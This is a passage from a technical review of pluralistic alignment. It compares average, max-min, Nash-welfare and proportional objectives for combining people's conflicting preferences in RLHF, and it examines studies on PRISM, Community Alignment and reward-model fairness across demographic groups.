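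Some rules outside that family are also unaffected by scale. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* discusses alongside Nash's, compares each party's gain with the largest gain it could have made. If both fallbacks are zero, policies A, B and C give the majority 100%, 70% and 50% of its best outcome, and the minority 20%, 80% and 100%. Policy B has the highest minimum, at 70%, and rescaling either group's utilities would not change these percentages. The scale argument therefore supports Nash welfare over the average and max-min, but it doesn't show that Nash welfare is the best rule.

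Nash welfare also corrects ratings only for differences in scale, not in zero point. A PRISM participant who keeps scores between 40 and 60 differs from one who uses the whole slider in both.

### Choosing a zero point

Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every party's reward. They acknowledge that the constant has no effect on predicted choices but can change which policy is best. The constant is 8.5 in their main simulation. If it were 30 and the preferences stayed the same, the best Nash policy would give one cluster its favourite response on two of the three prompts instead of one. A larger constant shrinks the percentage differences between utilities, which makes Nash welfare behave more like the average.

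Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, fix the zero point by assuming a known base policy earns the same expected reward on every objective. Their objectives are qualities such as safety and helpfulness, but they treat the rewards of different groups as a special case. For groups, the assumption means every group is equally satisfied with the base policy, which is doubtful if that policy already suits some groups better than others.

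*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on two-player games, sets each player's zero at the lowest payoff that player could get. In the three-policy example, this would give A and C zero Nash welfare, because A is the minority's worst policy and C is the majority's. Adding a policy that both groups consider even worse would lower both zeros and give A and C positive Nash welfare. The choice of zero matters little in the benchmark itself, where the three welfare functions largely agree.

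A developer could also follow Nash's bargaining model and use the starting language model as the fallback, since everyone keeps that model if training doesn't go ahead. But a group that already does well under the starting model then gets more, so some of that model's bias toward the majority would carry over to the trained one. Suppose the starting model is worth 4 to the majority and 0 to the minority. Their gains over it are 6 and 1 under policy A, 3 and 4 under B, and 1 and 5 under C. Weighted Nash welfare now selects A, with 3.5 against 3.3 for B.

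### Giving each group a share of the answers

Under proportional representation, each group should get its way about as often as its share of the population. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) describes a population in which half of the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Choosing the most popular response to every prompt gives the same half their first choice each time. Over six prompts, a proportional rule would choose the concise response three times, the detailed one twice and the cautious one once.

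The argument is strongest when groups are nearly equal in size. Suppose 51% of people want one kind of answer and 49% want the opposite. If the majority decides every answer, users are satisfied 51% of the time on average, but the minority never is. If the model gives each kind of answer in proportion to its support, average satisfaction falls to just over 50%, while the minority's rises from 0% to 49%. With a 70–30 split, the average falls much further, from 70% to 58%.

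Nash welfare gives the same proportional shares if each person values the answer they want at 1 and the other at 0. In this case, average welfare always selects the majority's answer, and max-min splits the answers evenly regardless of group size. But the Nash result also depends on where zero is set. With a 70–30 split, if each person values the answer they want at 7 and the other at 3, Nash welfare selects the majority's answer every time.

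Voting theorists have stricter and looser versions of proportionality. Justified representation guarantees a large enough group with shared preferences at least one decision that represents it. Extended justified representation guarantees that at least one member of the group gets as many decisions as the group's size entitles it to. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies proportionality for a single scoring rule applied to many decisions, which is closer to how a reward model works.

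Nash welfare and proportional representation don't suit questions with a correct answer. If 20% of people prefer a false explanation, a model shouldn't give it 20% of the time. Proportional answers can also frustrate users, who may get a response meant for someone else even when the model could have asked what they wanted.

### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the probability of each response to reflect the share of people who like it best. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback don't achieve this, because when there are two responses, both methods always produce the more popular one, however small its lead.

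Picking a random person and giving their favourite response would meet the standard exactly, but Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate that it would lose 26% of the achievable average welfare on Community Alignment. Pooled comparisons can't be used to work out how many people like each response best, but they can be used to calculate an upper limit. If a response beats its strongest rival 30% of the time, at most 30% of people can rank it first, because everyone who ranks it first would choose it over that rival. The method finds this limit for every response and makes each response's probability proportional to its limit.

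Suppose that in the earlier example with three types of annotator, those who want detail rank the concise response second, and everyone else ranks the detailed response second. The limits are then 1/2 for the concise response, 1/2 for the detailed one and 1/6 for the cautious one. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become probabilities of 43%, 43% and 14%, compared with true shares of 50%, 33% and 17%. The detailed response gets too much probability because the method can't distinguish first choices from second choices.

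The paper scores proportionality by dividing each response's probability by its share of first choices and taking the smallest result. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that some group's favourite never appears. The example scores 0.86. The method always scores 1 when there are only two responses, but no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M for every population when there are M responses.

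The rule also restricts strategic voting. A group that makes up 40% of the population cannot push its favourite response above 70% probability by misreporting its other preferences. A developer who wants more majority rule can raise a parameter β, which shifts probability toward responses with high limits.

The researchers first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At β = 0, its choices beat a randomly drawn film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. Its proportionality score was 0.49, while the other two scored 0.

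They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on three tasks. For the first, they simulated 1,000 people with different rankings of ten colours. For the other two, GPT-4.1 wrote responses for two invented groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population. The groups disagreed about whether answers should be simple or expert in one task, and friendly or unfriendly in the other. The table compares the method at β = 0 with direct preference optimization. Win rates are against the original model.

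| Task | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, direct preference optimization | Proportionality, proportional method | Proportionality, direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 62% | **86%** | **0.09** | 0.00 |
| Simple or expert | 76% | **77%** | **0.14** | 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly | 84% | **85%** | **0.50** | 0.38 |

The scores are far below 1, even on the two-group tasks, where proportionality should in theory be exact. If the 20% group loses out, a score of 0.50 means its preferred style appears in about 10% of responses, compared with about 8% under direct preference optimization. On the expertise task, both methods would give the minority its style only about 3% of the time. Kim and colleagues note that raising β increases the win rate at the expense of proportionality, but that this pattern is less clear on the two-group tasks than on colours, largely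 because GPT-4.1 also classified the responses, which added noise. They describe the results as initial evidence. None of the language model tests used real people's preferences.

### Pairwise calibrated rewards

A developer could also keep several reward models instead of fitting one to people who disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small weighted set of them, called an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score one higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to B, the models that score A higher should have 60% of the weight.

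The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward model. The developer can show users answers from several policies, merge the answers into one, pick the policy that best fits a user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights. The method needs several people's votes on the same responses but no record of who they are, so it can't recover the actual groups in the population.

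The researchers prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but that a small ensemble can come close. The number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted mean squared error. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) proposes three axioms for the related problem of representing many people's rankings fairly with a few rankings.

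In practice, Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining errors, then readjust the weights. If the current ensemble gives A all the weight on a question where voters split 60–40, the next reward model learns to favour B there. They trained ensembles of eight reward models on four datasets, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

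| Dataset | Pairs of responses | Who judged them | Average judgments per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% |

On prompts held out of training, two to four reward models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single reward model that picks one winner per pair. The improvement tapered off at about six models.

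Beating the best single reward model is easy on divided datasets. A single model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of (1 − p)² on a pair where a share p of annotators agree. An ensemble of two exactly opposite reward models with equal weight would predict a 50–50 split on every pair, for an error of (p − ½)². This ensemble beats the best single model whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average is below that threshold on MultiPref and just below it on HelpSteer2. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are better evidence that the ensembles learned something about which pairs are contested, although PersonalLLM contains no human judgments.

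Calibration could also mean including extreme views. The paper proves that a developer can remove outlying reward models without losing much calibration, but this guarantee is of little use when the population is divided. Under the guarantee, reward models that disagree with people at least β times as often as the best possible one together get at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, which is half when β = 3. On MultiPref, even the best reward model would disagree with about 37% of judgments, and no model can disagree three times as often because that would be more than 100%.

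Halpern and colleagues used PRISM only as a source of prompts for checking that the reward models in an ensemble differ. They explain that they couldn't train on datasets in which each annotator rated different responses. Community Alignment would fit better, because many of its annotators judged the same responses. It also records which of four responses each person liked best, which pairwise votes alone can't determine, so it could test both proportional methods more directly than the datasets their developers chose.

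### Nash welfare on PRISM and Community Alignment

Nobody appears to have trained a language model to maximize Nash welfare across people or groups on PRISM or Community Alignment. The closest work covers only parts of this. *GTAlign* (2025) trains a language model on a product of welfare scores and reports a 7.2% average improvement in social welfare, but its two parties are the user and the model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) fits country-specific reward models, one component of Nash training, to PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people in blind tests consistently preferred models fine-tuned on PRISM, but it studied personalization, which doesn't require a compromise between groups.

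The main thing missing is a defensible zero point for utility. PRISM's slider provides one only if "Terrible" means the same to everyone. Community Alignment has no ratings, but one of the four responses in each first turn was the model's default answer, so a researcher could measure each group's utility as its gain over that answer. Nash welfare would then apply only to policies that every group prefers to the default, and groups that already like the default would have the advantage described above.

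Training the policy is less of an obstacle. Xiong and Singh show how to replace a p-mean objective with a series of weighted averages that ordinary methods can handle. A developer who already has the best policy for each reward can combine those policies with almost no further training. But an experiment would still need policies trained for average, max-min and Nash welfare on the same reward models, and members of each group to judge the responses.

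## Which people gain and lose under each objective

Researchers have compared some of the four objectives on real people's judgments, but apparently never all four on the same data. Wojtowicz and colleagues come closest, by calculating how several rules would affect each annotator in Community Alignment. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) instead trained a small language model on survey answers from many countries, combining the countries' scores by taking their average, minimum or maximum. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) extended the comparison to three models and to US demographic groups. The table also includes earlier studies that used simulated groups or a related objective.

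| Study | Data | Unit | Pooled | Average | Max-min | Nash | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Community Alignment | 2,387 individuals | Yes | Yes | Floors on harm only | Missing | Calculated welfare |
| Srewa and colleagues, 2025 | Pew global surveys | Countries | Missing | Yes | Yes | Missing | Trained one language model |
| Srewa and colleagues, 2026 | Pew global and US surveys | Countries, US groups | Missing | Yes | Yes | Missing | Trained three language models |
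| *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* | GlobalOpinionQA | Five countries | Yes | Missing | Largest loss | Missing | Trained one language model |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Simulated choices | Constructed groups | Yes | Missing | Yes | Missing | Trained two language models |
| Zhong and colleagues | Simulated choices | 24 simulated parties | Yes | Missing | Missing | Yes | Calculated welfare |
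| None known | PRISM | – | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | – |

No study appears to have trained policies for two or more of the welfare objectives on PRISM or Community Alignment, although lesser-known work may have done so.

### From fitted preferences to gains and losses

Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the Community Alignment annotators who had given at least 20 responses. They used a text-embedding model to turn each candidate response into numbers, reduced the numbers to 15 interpretable features, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's own choices. This gave each person 15 weights, which measure how much that person likes or dislikes each feature.

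They then imagine a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses. A person's welfare under that model is the average, over all comparisons, of

(utility of A − utility of B) × (chance that the model chooses A − ½)

A model that picks between two responses by coin flip gives everyone zero welfare. The researchers count anyone with negative welfare as harmed, because that person would have done better with the coin flip. This is a mild sense of harm, since the person might still find both responses useful.

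Since utility is a weighted sum of features, a model affects people's welfare only through 15 numbers, called its impact. Each number is the average difference between A and B on one feature, multiplied by the model's chance of choosing A minus ½. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Finding the model with the highest average welfare is therefore a linear optimization problem, and it remains one if the developer sets a minimum welfare for everyone.

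In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A by 1.5 points and 40% prefer B by 2.5. This shows who gains and who loses under each rule on a single comparison. A random dictatorship picks a person at random and gives the response that person prefers.

| Rule | Chance of choosing A | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 0% | −0.75 | +1.25 | **+0.05** |
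| Pooled RLHF | 52% | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.002 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | +0.15 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| Highest average with nobody below −0.15 | 40% | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Highest average with nobody below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximizing the average harms the majority here, because the minority has stronger preferences. Requiring that no person's result fall below zero leaves the coin flip as the only option. This floor is less restrictive with many comparisons, because a person's gains on some can offset their losses on others.

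A floor gives extra weight in the average only to people who would otherwise fall below it. Under max-min, the developer sets the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach at once, then chooses the policy with the highest average among those that meet it.

### Why pooled RLHF resembles asking a random labeller

In the table, pooled RLHF chooses A 52% of the time, which is also how often a randomly chosen annotator would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a version of this holds across many comparisons. As in the Borda count proof, predicted and actual choice rates must balance once the pooled loss is at its minimum. With feature-based rewards, this means that, for every feature,

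average of (actual choice rate − predicted choice rate) × feature difference = 0

The predicted rates may be wrong on particular comparisons, but the errors cancel out when multiplied by the feature differences and averaged. Welfare depends only on those feature-weighted averages, so replacing the predicted rates with the actual ones changes nobody's welfare. The pooled model therefore gives each person the same welfare as a system that answers every question by picking one of its labellers at random and copying that labeller's choice.

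The result assumes that people will later face the same mix of comparisons as in training, and that the model chooses between responses with the probabilities the reward model predicts. A policy does this if the two responses start out equally likely and the KL penalty has strength β = 1. Developers often use a weaker penalty. At β = 0.2, the chance of A in the example would rise from 52% to 60%, and it would approach 100% as β approached 0. As the penalty weakens, the model therefore behaves less like a random labeller and comes closer to always choosing the response with the higher pooled score.

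Pooling also rewards people who choose consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an annotator can always gain by labelling as if their preferences were stronger. In the example, members of the minority choose B 92% of the time and could lower the model's chance of choosing A by picking B every time. A random dictatorship removes this incentive because it depends only on which response each person prefers.

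### Who loses on Community Alignment

The average-welfare optimum, pooled RLHF and the random dictatorship each produced welfare that varied widely between annotators, and each left some people with negative welfare. For the main results, the researchers multiplied everyone's fitted preferences by 100, which makes simulated choices almost perfectly consistent. They found that welfare varies more between annotators as choices become more consistent, so the main results probably exaggerate the gap between the best- and worst-off for people who choose as noisily as real annotators do.

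Floors removed harm beyond the chosen limit by construction, and average welfare fell as the floor approached zero. The paper plots this drop but gives no number for it. Most of the drop came from protecting a few annotators whose welfare would otherwise have been below the floor. When the researchers removed one of these annotators from the data, nearly everyone else gained, because the model could move back toward the average-welfare optimum. The pattern was similar when each person could lose at most 5% of their own best achievable welfare.

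The random dictatorship lost 26.0% of the optimal average welfare. It can lose nearly all of it when a few people care intensely about something most others mildly oppose, but that pattern did not arise. On average, comparisons split people 80–20. If every comparison split this way and everyone cared equally, the random dictatorship would lose 40%. The actual loss is smaller because comparisons with broad agreement contribute more of the total welfare.

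In the same calculation on three other datasets, the loss was larger where people agreed less: 15.7% for choices about kidney allocation, 31.0% for distributing donated food, and 41.8% for trolley problems. People allocating kidneys mostly agree on which features should count for or against a patient, while Community Alignment annotators often want opposite things.

In return for this loss, the random dictatorship had the smallest variation in welfare between people when choices were highly consistent. Pooled RLHF came second, with much more variation. The two methods would give the same result for perfectly consistent annotators if each person were equally likely to have labelled every comparison. But Community Alignment annotators judged different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

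The results are much less informative about demographic groups. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate how much each person's participation raises or lowers every other person's welfare, which they call an externality. They chart the averages for demographic groups under the average-welfare optimum and pooled RLHF, but don't state the values or conclude that any group gains or loses. They also leave open whether developers could limit the effect of one demographic group on another.

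Estimating these effects separately from two random halves of each person's comparisons gave two sets of estimates with a correlation of only 0.39. By the usual formula for combining halves, estimates from all the data would have a reliability of about 0.56, so nearly half of their variation would be noise. Average effects over large groups should be more reliable than differences between two individuals.

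Welfare estimates were more robust in a second check, which used a more complex model that let a feature's benefit rise or fall as its amount increased. People's welfare under this model and the simpler one had a correlation of 0.79. If the more complex model were true, deploying the simpler one would lose 4.0% of welfare. The simpler model predicted 74.5% of held-out choices correctly and the more complex one 77.3%, though its probabilities were less accurate. About a quarter of real choices therefore went against the fitted preferences the researchers used to calculate each person's gains and losses.

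### Average, minimum and adaptive weights on survey answers

Srewa and colleagues use federated learning, in which each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. The policy receives a survey question and assigns a probability to each answer option, or ranks the options. A separate predictor for each country estimates how people there would answer and scores the policy by how closely it matches that estimate. The server combines the scores into one reward for proximal policy optimization. The prompt doesn't name a country, so the policy must give everyone the same answer.

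The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups with low past scores. It keeps a running score h for each group and makes the group's weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1). A group with a running score of 0.81 gets about 1.35 times the weight of a group with 0.84. This correction is gentler than that of the minimum rule, which considers only the lowest score.

In the 2025 study, the adaptive rule reverted to a plain average whenever countries' scores for a response were similar enough to give a fairness index of at least 0.9. The index is 1 when all the scores are equal. For two of the measures of distance between probabilities, the index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before this training began, so the adaptive rule probably never took effect. Its scores with those measures match those of plain averaging. Using adaptive weights with them, as the paper recommends, is therefore the same in practice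 as averaging.

The rules did differ on the ranking task. The table shows results when the reward was a Borda score, which here gives credit for each option placed correctly and more credit for the top positions.

| Rule, 2025 study | Average score | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | **0.47** |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | **0.61** | 0.45 |

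The worst-off country scored lower under training on the minimum than under any of the other three rules. The paper's text reports 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but that is the rule's average score.

In the second study, Srewa and colleagues used a higher threshold, 0.99, for reverting to an average, so the adaptive rule stayed active for most of training. They used Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion). Each cell below gives the average score and then the worst group's score, with the best worst-group score in bold.

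| Task and survey | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, global | Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / **0.843** |
| Probabilities, global | Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / **0.834** |
| Probabilities, global | Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / **0.809** |
| Probabilities, US | Gemma | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / **0.842** |
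| Probabilities, US | Llama | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / **0.841** |
| Ranking, global | Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / **0.461** |
| Ranking, global | Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / **0.487** |
| Ranking, global | Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / **0.429** |
| Ranking, US | Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / **0.315** |
| Ranking, US | Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / **0.294** | 0.499 / 0.285 |
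| Ranking, US | Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / **0.237** | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The adaptive rule usually did best for the worst group. Its largest advantage over averaging, 28%, was on the global ranking task with Gemma. One exception was Qwen on the US probability task, where the minimum rule had an average score of 0.823 and the adaptive rule 0.780.

The worst group did better under the minimum rule than under averaging in all six ranking tests, but about the same or slightly worse in four of the five probability tests in the table. The exception was Qwen on the global survey, where training on the average failed, leaving the average score slightly below its starting value of 0.730.

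These results don't establish what the objectives themselves would do. A policy that maximized the average could not have a lower average than one trained for something else, yet the adaptive rule has the higher average in ten of the eleven rows. Either training stopped short of the best policy or the scores are very noisy. The two papers also report opposite results for Gemma with the global survey and the Borda reward. The worst country did better under averaging in the 2025 paper and under the minimum in the 2026 paper.

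The fairness index adds to the doubt. In the second study, averaging had an index about 0.03 lower than the minimum rule in nearly every probability test, even where the gap between the average and worst-group scores was the same under both rules. The paper doesn't explain this difference, and the first study didn't find it.

The minimum rule also differs from the max-min objective defined earlier because it takes the lowest score for each response before averaging over prompts. It might therefore protect Egypt on one question and Japan on the next. The worst-group scores in the tables come from averaging first, so the minimum rule optimizes a different quantity from the one the researchers use to evaluate it. This may partly explain why it doesn't reliably help the worst-off country.

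All the scores measure closeness to predicted survey answers. Srewa and colleagues used predictions because many countries lacked answers to some questions, and they used the same predictor for training and evaluation. A policy could therefore improve its scores by learning the predictor's mistakes.

### Which groups reward models fit best and worst

Most developers have not used any of these rules and train their reward models on pooled data. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine such models against PRISM. For each pair of responses, they recorded whether the reward model and the participant preferred the same one, then calculated each group's agreement rate and the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

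| Attribute | Smallest gap among nine models | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Education | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

Religion has the widest gap for eight of the nine models, but it also has some of PRISM's smallest groups. A group of five people can easily have an unusually high or low rate by chance. Location has narrower gaps but stronger statistical evidence. For one reward model built on Mistral 7B, the gap was 14.9 points for religion and 8.1 for location, but the p-value for location was about ten orders of magnitude smaller. Both p-values are probably too small, because the test treats many judgments from one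 person as independent.

A reward model's scores can also match a group's ratings less closely because the group's members rate less consistently or ask harder questions. Question difficulty can differ between groups because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts.

Li and colleagues tried to measure more directly whether reward models score particular viewpoints higher. They asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then had reward models score the answers. Among religious categories, answers written as a non-religious or agnostic person had the highest average scores, about −6.3 and −6.4, and those written as a Buddhist or a follower of a folk religion had the lowest, at −7.2. Answers written as someone from the US scored −5.3, compared with −6.1 for those written as someone from Latin America or the Caribbean. Answers written as a non-binary person scored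 about half a point lower than those written as a man or a woman.

If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the 0.8-point difference between the US and Latin America corresponds to a 69% chance that the answer written as an American is preferred to the one written as a Latin American. But GPT-4o wrote every answer, and it may write more convincingly as some people than as others. The test measures how reward models score GPT-4o's portrayals of groups, and those portrayals might differ a lot from what the groups' members want.

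Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined seven older reward models using OpinionQA, the collection of US polls covering 60 demographic groups. The study converted each model's scores for the answer options into probabilities and compared them with a group's actual answers. The best-matched people lived in the American South and had less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and those who chose "Other" as their political party also ranked high. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

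The reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they mostly matched the same groups better. The correlation between their rankings of groups averaged 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and close to zero for citizenship. Switching to a different reward model may therefore change which ethnic group is worst served, but probably not which income group.

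The measure itself may account for some of the ranking. A reward model that scores every option about equally produces nearly equal probabilities, which most closely match groups whose members give a wide range of answers. A group with strong shared views would then rank poorly even if the reward model had no bias against those views. This might explain why committed religious and political groups did badly.

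### What fairness constraints change

A developer can also reduce these gaps by training the reward model differently. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models to give the same score to answers that GPT-4o wrote on behalf of different groups, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Averaged over the nine attributes, the gap in agreement with PRISM participants fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other.

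The fine-tuning also made the reward model less accurate, lowering scores on general tests of conversation, safety and reasoning by 3 to 11 points. The larger model dropped from 84.9 to 73.9 on difficult conversations and from 94.5 to 86.1 on reasoning. The researchers say that agreement improved for groups the model had fitted poorly, and sometimes fell slightly for groups it had fitted well. Without the penalty, the fine-tuning could fully meet its objective by giving every response the same score, which would make all groups equal but leave the reward model useless to them.

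*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the fairness requirement while the reward model trains. For each group, the method calculates the average probability the reward model gives to the response that people chose. Under the simplest version, demographic parity, these averages may differ by at most a set amount. Training raises the penalty for exceeding the limit until the reward model complies. Other versions compare groups separately for right and wrong predictions, or within categories such as age that may legitimately affect an answer.

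The paper proves that the remaining unfairness shrinks with more training and more data, but the part due to limited data depends on the size of the smallest group. In a test predicting employment from US census data, the method reduced the largest gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007. Accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% for an unconstrained model, a difference within the margin of error. The paper also reports that several language models produced less biased and less harmful output, with quality maintained or improved.

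Parity and max-min can favour different reward models. If one model predicts 75% of the majority's choices and 66% of the minority's, and another predicts 65% for both, max-min favours the first. Parity favours the second, even though it predicts both groups' choices less accurately. When two groups always want opposite responses, a shared reward model that gives response A probability p predicts one group's choices with probability p and the other's with probability 1 − p. Parity therefore requires p = ½, the same coin flip that a floor of zero produced.

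The groups in this method also don't have to be the people who gave the feedback. Choi and colleagues allow the sensitive attribute to describe someone mentioned in the prompt, such as in a question about whether Alice or Bob is better at mathematics. Preventing a reward model from assuming that Bob is better protects the people the language model talks about, but it doesn't ensure that the model serves female and male users equally well.

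### Recognizable minorities or people with unusual tastes

Max-min's supporters usually have a recognizable minority in mind, and the MaxMin-RLHF experiments were designed so that the minority was badly served. On Community Alignment, the people who needed a guaranteed minimum were a few individuals whose preferences conflicted with most other people's. The published results don't show that these individuals share a religion, an ethnicity or a country. They might belong to a neglected minority, or they might come from every group and prefer unusually short answers.

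Some people may only appear to have unusual preferences. Suppose all 2,387 annotators had the same true welfare and each estimate had an independent random error. The lowest estimate would still be about 3.5 standard errors below the average. An individual max-min rule would give full priority to that person, even though their preferences were no different from anyone else's. Averaging the estimates for 100 people would reduce the error tenfold, which is a good reason to apply max-min to groups.

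Individual max-min may also achieve very little. It can give everyone more than zero only if some policy benefits all 2,387 people at once. If every policy except random choice harms at least one of them, only random choice protects everyone, and it ignores everything the other annotators agree on. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not report a run at the max-min floor, so it's unclear how close Community Alignment is to this case.

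When the units are demographic groups, max-min protects a group that people can name, but that group need not be a minority. Srewa and colleagues show results for eight groups under the adaptive rule for Gemma on the US probability task, and men scored lowest. Some group outside the eight must have scored lower, but the paper doesn't name it.

Researchers could use Community Alignment's demographic profiles to check whether the people whose welfare falls below a floor belong to a recognizable group. They could identify these people, see which of them still fall below the floor when only half of each person's comparisons are used, and compare the profiles of those who do with everyone else's. If one group made up a much larger share of them than of the sample, a floor for that group would protect many of the same people, and the welfare others lost to it would be easier to justify publicly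 than a loss imposed to protect a few individuals whose low welfare is unexplained. If their profiles matched the rest of the sample, demographic max-min would miss most of them, and letting people adjust the assistant to their own tastes would probably help them more.

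## How large the disagreements between demographic groups are

An objective that protects demographic groups changes a model's answers only if the groups want different things. Suppose two equally large groups face a choice between responses X and Y, and 60% of each group prefers X. Always giving X satisfies 60% of each group, so average welfare, max-min and Nash welfare all select it. If 60% of the first group but only 40% of the second prefers X, always giving X satisfies only 40% of the second group. Max-min would instead mix the two responses evenly, which satisfies 50% of each group on average. If the whole first group prefers X and the whole second group prefers Y, the same mixture raises satisfaction in the worse-off group from 0% to 50%.

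In the last two cases, half of the population prefers each response, so the amount of disagreement is the same. But the worse-off group gains 10 points from being protected in one case and 50 in the other. Evidence that people disagree a lot therefore doesn't show that demographic groups do.

### Which topics people raise

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and in their first case study, Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people start different conversations. They automatically grouped the opening prompts by similarity, which placed about 70% of them in 22 topics. For each topic, they estimated how the chance of raising it varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and conversation type.

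Of the 638 demographic effects estimated, 73 (11%) were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity than men did. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than people aged 18 to 24, and less about relationships and job hunting. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans.

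These traits explain little of what any one person asks about. On average, the estimates accounted for 3% of the variation in whether a prompt was about a given topic, ranging from 0.8% for AI to 11% for managing relationships. Even these figures include the effect of conversation type. But the percentages are low partly because each topic is rare. If one group raises a topic in 4% of its prompts, twice the rate of an equally large second group, group membership explains only 0.3% of the variation.

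Kirk and colleagues also looked for nearly identical prompts and found 273 clusters, averaging just under four prompts each. In 84% of the clusters, the participants who wrote the prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a typical random sample of the same size. The exceptions included clusters about American gun laws and Scottish independence, where the prompts came mostly from White participants from the country concerned.

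### Which models people prefer

The second case study compared groups' rankings of the 21 models, using 6,669 opening prompts from 1,246 people who had each held the same number of conversations of each type. Kirk and colleagues compared ratings in pairs, counting scores within five points of each other as a tie. They then ranked the models by how much time someone would spend at each if they moved between models at random, but more often toward models that won these comparisons.

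Some groups' rankings differed noticeably from the overall one. PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 2 7B fell seven places among those from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those from Africa. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

Mistral's rise of seven places out of 21 could reflect a small difference in scores, since ranks don't show how far apart the models are. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models came out fairly even. PRISM has only 118 participants born in Africa, so chance could account for some of Mistral's rise.

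The rankings also don't compare groups' ratings of the same responses. Suppose a model earns an average rating of 80 on recipes and 40 on politics from every group. A group whose prompts are 80% recipes and 20% politics would give the model an average of 72, and a group with the reverse mix would give it 48. The two groups would seem to disagree by 24 points even though their tastes are identical. Balancing the conversation types removes only part of this problem, because people choose their own subjects within each type.

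The same confound affects comparisons between individuals. *PEARL* (2026) reports that participants' average ratings of a model have a standard deviation of more than 13 points, even for the model they agree on most, and interprets this as people judging the same output differently. But participants rarely saw the same output. This spread combines differences in taste with differences in prompts and in how people use the slider. Many of the averages also come from only one or two answers.

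### Principles extracted from two PRISM groups

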